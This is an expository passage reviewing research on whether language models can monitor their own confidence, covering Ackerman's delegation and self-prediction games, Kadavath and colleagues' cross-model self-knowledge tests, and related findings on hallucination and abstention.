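A model's statements about its own mind are hard to interpret, because its training text is full of people describing their own. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Christopher Ackerman, 2025) avoids relying on such statements by adapting experiments designed for animals. Christopher Ackerman is not the Ackerman who studied when people opt out of problems.

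In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt includes a record of how the teammate did on similar questions. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should hand over any question it has less than a 60% chance of getting right. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it handed over the ones it tended to get wrong.

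A model could also succeed by noticing which questions look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for topic, length and other visible features, and for human ratings of difficulty where they existed. For models whose output probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, the analysis measures the link between a model's choices and its own success beyond what the question's apparent difficulty explains.

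Many of the 17 models showed that link, but it was weak. The highest correlation was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, and few models showed the link on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better. The link was stronger, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model, when Ackerman compared choices with how widely a model had spread its probability over the possible answers. A model should keep a question if it gives the four options 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and pass it on if it gives each 25%. These probabilities were only poor to moderate guides to which answers were right, so a model that followed them perfectly would still have made mistakes.

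Models also varied in their willingness to delegate, and some rarely did so even when the record showed that the teammate had been right every time. Such a model may have a usable confidence signal but not act on it, which is why Goldsmith and Koriat wanted research on animals to separate monitoring from control. Ackerman suggests that post-training discourages some models from delegating, and that this may explain GPT-5's unimpressive results.

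His other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman repeats a question from the earlier test and tells the model, truthfully or not, that its previous answer was wrong, without showing that answer. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Because rewording a prompt can itself change the answer, he compared the results with those from a version in which he told the model that its earlier response had been lost in transmission. Recent models had modest success. Some seemed to use strategies other than predicting their own answers, but none of the alternatives he tested explained the results of OpenAI's GPT models. The models that did well on this test were not always those that did well at delegating, so predicting one's own answer may be a different skill from estimating one's confidence.

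### Habits of speech and internal signals

A sceptic could say that "I don't know" is only a habit of speech, which a model has learned from people who write it in reply to certain kinds of question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes an example that supports this view. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Its answers showed that it had no stable belief about the date, yet the instruction did not make it decline.

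Kadavath and colleagues ran a sharper test of whether a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. They took two models, A and B, of the same design and size but trained on different text. In a set of trivia questions, A alone was right on 650 and B alone on 826. Each model estimated its chance of knowing each answer. A's estimates averaged 46.3% on the questions only A got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. B's averaged 40.9% on the first group and 47.7% on the second. General difficulty cannot explain this pattern, because each model gave higher estimates for the questions only it got right, though only by about six points.

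They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted A's successes as well as A did, both with a discrimination of 0.863. A predicted B's successes less well than B did, at 0.846 against 0.872. Much of a model's apparent self-knowledge could therefore come from information about which questions similar models tend to get wrong. The same is true of people, whose feelings of knowing predicted their recognition less well than statistics about other people did.

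Refusals can be habits of speech and still depend on internal signals, as seems to happen when recognizing a name switches off a refusal. The experiments that altered this signal are the best evidence against the view that refusals are only verbal habits, because the reply changed while the question's wording stayed the same. Ackerman's games also show that models can use some information about their own confidence without being asked to describe it. These signals are real but limited, and post-training strongly influences whether a model's words reflect them.

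These experiments give less support to Dennett's suggestion about language, though they do not refute it. After pretraining, the models had many words for doubt, but they needed further training or carefully chosen prompts to use them appropriately. The confidence signal also did not depend on words, since Kadavath and colleagues could read it from an added output. A fair test would compare these models with equally capable networks that had never learned language, but no such networks exist for these kinds of questions. The reasoning models come closest to Dennett's picture of a child who learns by talking to herself, because they write comments that they can use in later steps. In AbstentionBench, however, they often wrote down appropriate doubts and then gave a definite answer anyway.
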